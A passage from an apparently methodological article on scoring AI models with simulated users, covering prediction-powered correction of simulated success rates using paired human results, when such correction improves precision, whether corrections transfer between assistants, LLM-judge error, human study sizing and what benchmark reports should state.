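The reference ranking is less reliable than a human vote. It comes from about 1,000 other real sessions per assistant, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled the users' reactions. The same model labeled the simulated users' reactions, so the rankings could agree because it made the same mistake in both, such as reading a curt "ok" as approval. Meshi and colleagues also found that people keep much of their frustration to themselves. The end of a session counts in the assistant's favor, whether the user finished or gave up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the profiles, which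 may have helped the Sonnet 5 simulator.

It is also hard to decide what counts as matching the individual user. In another session, a real user liked an assistant's suggestion of a channel about alternate history. With a different assistant, the simulated user chose internet mysteries. VISTA and SWE-Together gave the simulated user full marks for keeping the goal, while the new suite rated the choice a major departure. That seems harsh, because the real user had picked the topic from one assistant's ideas and might have picked a different topic from another list. The profiles can also include the first assistant's choices. One listed two speech models as the user's requirements, although the assistant had introduced them.

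### Correcting a simulated score with people

These tests don't tell a developer how often an assistant would succeed with people. A method called prediction-powered inference can estimate this by combining many simulated results with a few human ones. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, describe an improved version. Applied to an assistant, the basic method has three steps:

1. Run simulated conversations on a large random set of tasks and compute the success rate.
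2. Draw a separate, smaller random set from the same pool. Have both a person and a simulated user do each of these tasks with the assistant.
3. Add the average difference between the paired results to the success rate from the first step.

corrected rate = simulated rate on separate tasks + (human rate − simulated rate on paired tasks)

Suppose the assistant succeeds in 70% of 1,000 separate simulated runs. On 100 paired tasks, it succeeds with 60% of people and 72% of simulated users. The corrected rate is

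0.70 + (0.60 − 0.72) = 0.58

The same numbers in a different order show what the simulator contributes:

0.60 + (0.70 − 0.72) = 0.58

The paired tasks were 2 points easier than usual for simulated users, so they were probably slightly easier for people too. Subtracting those 2 points from the human result of 60% gives an estimate of 58%. The simulator's overestimate of success cancels out because it raises both simulated rates equally. A simulator can therefore be far off on the success rate and still improve the estimate, as long as the same tasks are hard for simulated users and for people.

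The paired tasks must be a random sample of the tasks the developer cares about, and the developer must not have tuned the simulator on them. The developer can include a larger share of hard tasks, but must then know each task's chance of selection and weight the results accordingly. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the method that uses this weighting.

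### When the correction beats the human sample alone

Correcting a score removes bias but adds noise from the simulated runs. Write h and s for the standard deviations of the human and simulated results, n for the number of pairs, N for the number of separate runs, and ρ for the correlation between the paired results. Then

variance of the corrected rate = s² / N + (h² + s² − 2ρhs) / n

The variance of the human rate alone is h² / n. The corrected rate is more precise only if

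ρ > (1 + n / N) × s / (2h)

For results that are either success or failure, the standard deviation is √(p × (1 − p)), or 0.490 for people and 0.458 for the simulator. The break-even correlation is 1.1 × 0.458 / (2 × 0.490) = 0.51. If the correlation is lower, the developer would get a more precise answer by ignoring the simulator.

Angelopoulos and colleagues solve this problem by giving the simulator a weight λ:

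weighted rate = human rate + λ × (simulated rate on separate tasks − simulated rate on paired tasks)

With λ = 0 the estimate is the human rate, and with λ = 1 it is the full correction. The variance is lowest at λ = ρh / (s × (1 + n / N)), which can be estimated from the data. *Augmented Hypothesis Testing with Persona-Based LLM Simulations* (2026) explains that a method like this should help when predictions are good, do about as well as human data alone when they are bad, and get worse only gradually in between. The table applies these formulas to the example.

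| Correlation ρ | Margin, people only | Margin, unweighted | Margin, weighted | Best weight | Number of people the weighted result is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±9.6 points | ±13.5 | ±9.6 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.2 | ±9.6 | ±12.1 | ±9.4 | 0.19 | 104 |
| 0.5 | ±9.6 | ±9.7 | ±8.4 | 0.49 | 129 |
| 0.7 | ±9.6 | ±7.8 | ±7.2 | 0.68 | 180 |

Weighting keeps the correction from making the estimate worse, but it helps little when simulated results correlate weakly with human ones. The best available evidence on τ-bench suggests that the correlation is low. In Kantharuban and Mueller's paired conversations, simulated results predicted human ones with macro-F1 scores of 0.56 to 0.62. If the simulated and human success rates are equal, macro-F1 is (1 + ρ) / 2, so these scores imply correlations of roughly 0.12 to 0.24. At that level, unweighted correction would make the estimate worse. With the best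 weight and ten separate simulated runs per pair, a study of 100 people would be as precise as an uncorrected study of at most about 106.

Gains elsewhere have been modest too. Hullman and colleagues cite a study in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones was at best equivalent to having 11,275 human decisions. Another study, of two large social surveys, found gains of up to 14%.

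Running the simulator several times on each task and averaging the results should help, because a single success or failure is partly luck. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) recommend averaging for this reason in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, and suggest that 5 to 10 runs remove much of the noise. But more runs won't help if the tasks that are hard for the simulator differ from those that are hard for people, as seemed to be the case when Bean and colleagues' simulated patients named conditions.

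Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have enough human data to estimate a simulator's bias would do just as well with the human data alone. For a single success rate, it currently seems that they would in most cases. The paired study is still worth running because it supplies the human result and shows how wrong the simulator is. But 100 pairs measure that error only roughly. With a correlation of 0.2, the estimate of the simulator's 12-point error in the example has a margin of about ±12 points.

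### Will the correction work for the next assistant?

Developers would save much more money if they could measure the correction once and reuse it, but the simulator's error may differ between assistants. In the example, the simulator overstates assistant A's success by 12 points. Suppose a new version, B, scores 76% with the simulator. Subtracting 12 points gives 64%, which is higher than A's 58%. But if B is more confident and the simulator accepts more of B's mistakes, the error for B could be 20 points. B's real success rate would then be 56%, and the developer would release a worse assistant.

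Persson and colleagues set out two conditions for reusing a correction in a new setting. The first, surrogacy, is that the simulated result captures everything about a change to the assistant that matters to people. Suppose two assistants do equally well with simulated users, but one writes long replies that people skim. People will do worse with the long-winded assistant, and a correction based only on the simulated results cannot show the difference. The second condition, comparability, is that a given simulated result implies the same human result in the new setting as in the old one.

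Developers can check surrogacy on past changes by testing whether corrected predictions match human results for each version. This test can show that the correction is wrong, but not that it will work for a new change, because a new assistant can always affect people in a way that none of the old ones did. Persson and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data, but their example isn't very convincing because the correction was off by 0.14 on a new effect of 0.72 and had already been off by 0.12 on an old effect of 0.30.

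Their real example comes from the news site Upworthy, which had randomly shown its visitors different headlines for the same article. In 417 tests, only one of the two headlines was a question. GPT-4o mini predicted how often people would click on each headline, and its raw predictions recovered only 39% of the real effect of using a question. Corrections learned from other tests in the same archive raised this to 62% with one flexible method and 68% with another. The remaining gap could be due to chance, which is a weaker result than Persson and colleagues' claim that these corrections close the gap. The tests involved small changes to headlines on one site, so a correction should transfer more easily between them than between two different assistants.

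Hullman and colleagues object more broadly to validating simulated people in one setting and then relying on them in another. Even a simulator that is usually right can distort a comparison if its errors are related to what is being compared. They cite a study that compared language models with people on 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. A developer who tests a useless change with simulated users could therefore easily see an improvement.

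A correction based on one group of people may also fail for another. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, a correction based on speakers of Standard American English would still have overestimated success by 11 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The survey corrections that Zerhoudi tested did carry over to new countries, but only for the same question.

Corrections can go out of date as well. Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe how Meta tests assistants for businesses. The company treats the simulated user as a measuring instrument with its own version number, and releases it only after checking that it sticks to the customer's task and behaves stably. LLM judges need similar care, because their errors shrink real changes:

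measured change = (share of failures caught − share of successes wrongly flagged) × real change

A judge that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 20% of successes would make a 10-point improvement look like 6 points. Luo and Gao say these error rates have to be measured again whenever the product, its users, the judge's prompt or the underlying model changes.

### How large should the human study be?

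A small human study can reveal a large error in a simulated user's results, but it can't distinguish between assistants with similar success rates. With 100 people per assistant and success rates around 60%, the difference between two assistants has a margin of error of about ±14 percentage points. Reducing this to ±5 points would take about 740 people per assistant, or somewhat fewer if people try both assistants on the same tasks.

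Persson and colleagues suggest choosing the size by comparing the cost of the study with the cost of a wrong decision:

total cost = participants × cost per participant + users × loss per user × chance of a wrong decision

If a bad release would cost 5 cents for each of a million users, a wrong decision costs $50,000. A study with 100 participants at $10 each costs $1,000, so it is worth running if it lowers the chance of that mistake by more than 2 percentage points. A study is worth more when the new assistant differs a lot from earlier ones, because past results are then less informative about it.

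### What a benchmark report should state

Readers can judge a score from simulated users only if they know how the researchers produced it. A report should therefore include:

- The exact model and version that played the user, with its settings, because even two versions of the same model can give very different scores.
- The full prompt and everything else the simulated user received, including where any persona or profile came from.
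- Separate results for several simulators, preferably from different developers, because an average would hide how much the score depends on the simulator.
- The number of failures that the simulated user or the test environment caused, since these say little about the assistant.
- A paired human sample, with the number of people, how the researchers recruited them and how they chose the tasks. The report should give the human and simulated results on the same tasks, their correlation, and any weight used in a correction.
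- The claim that the evidence supports, including which assistants, tasks and people it covers. In the worked example, with a correlation of 0.2, a report could say that the assistant would succeed on 50% to 69% of these tasks with people like the participants. To say that it beats a competitor, the researchers would need people to try the competitor too.
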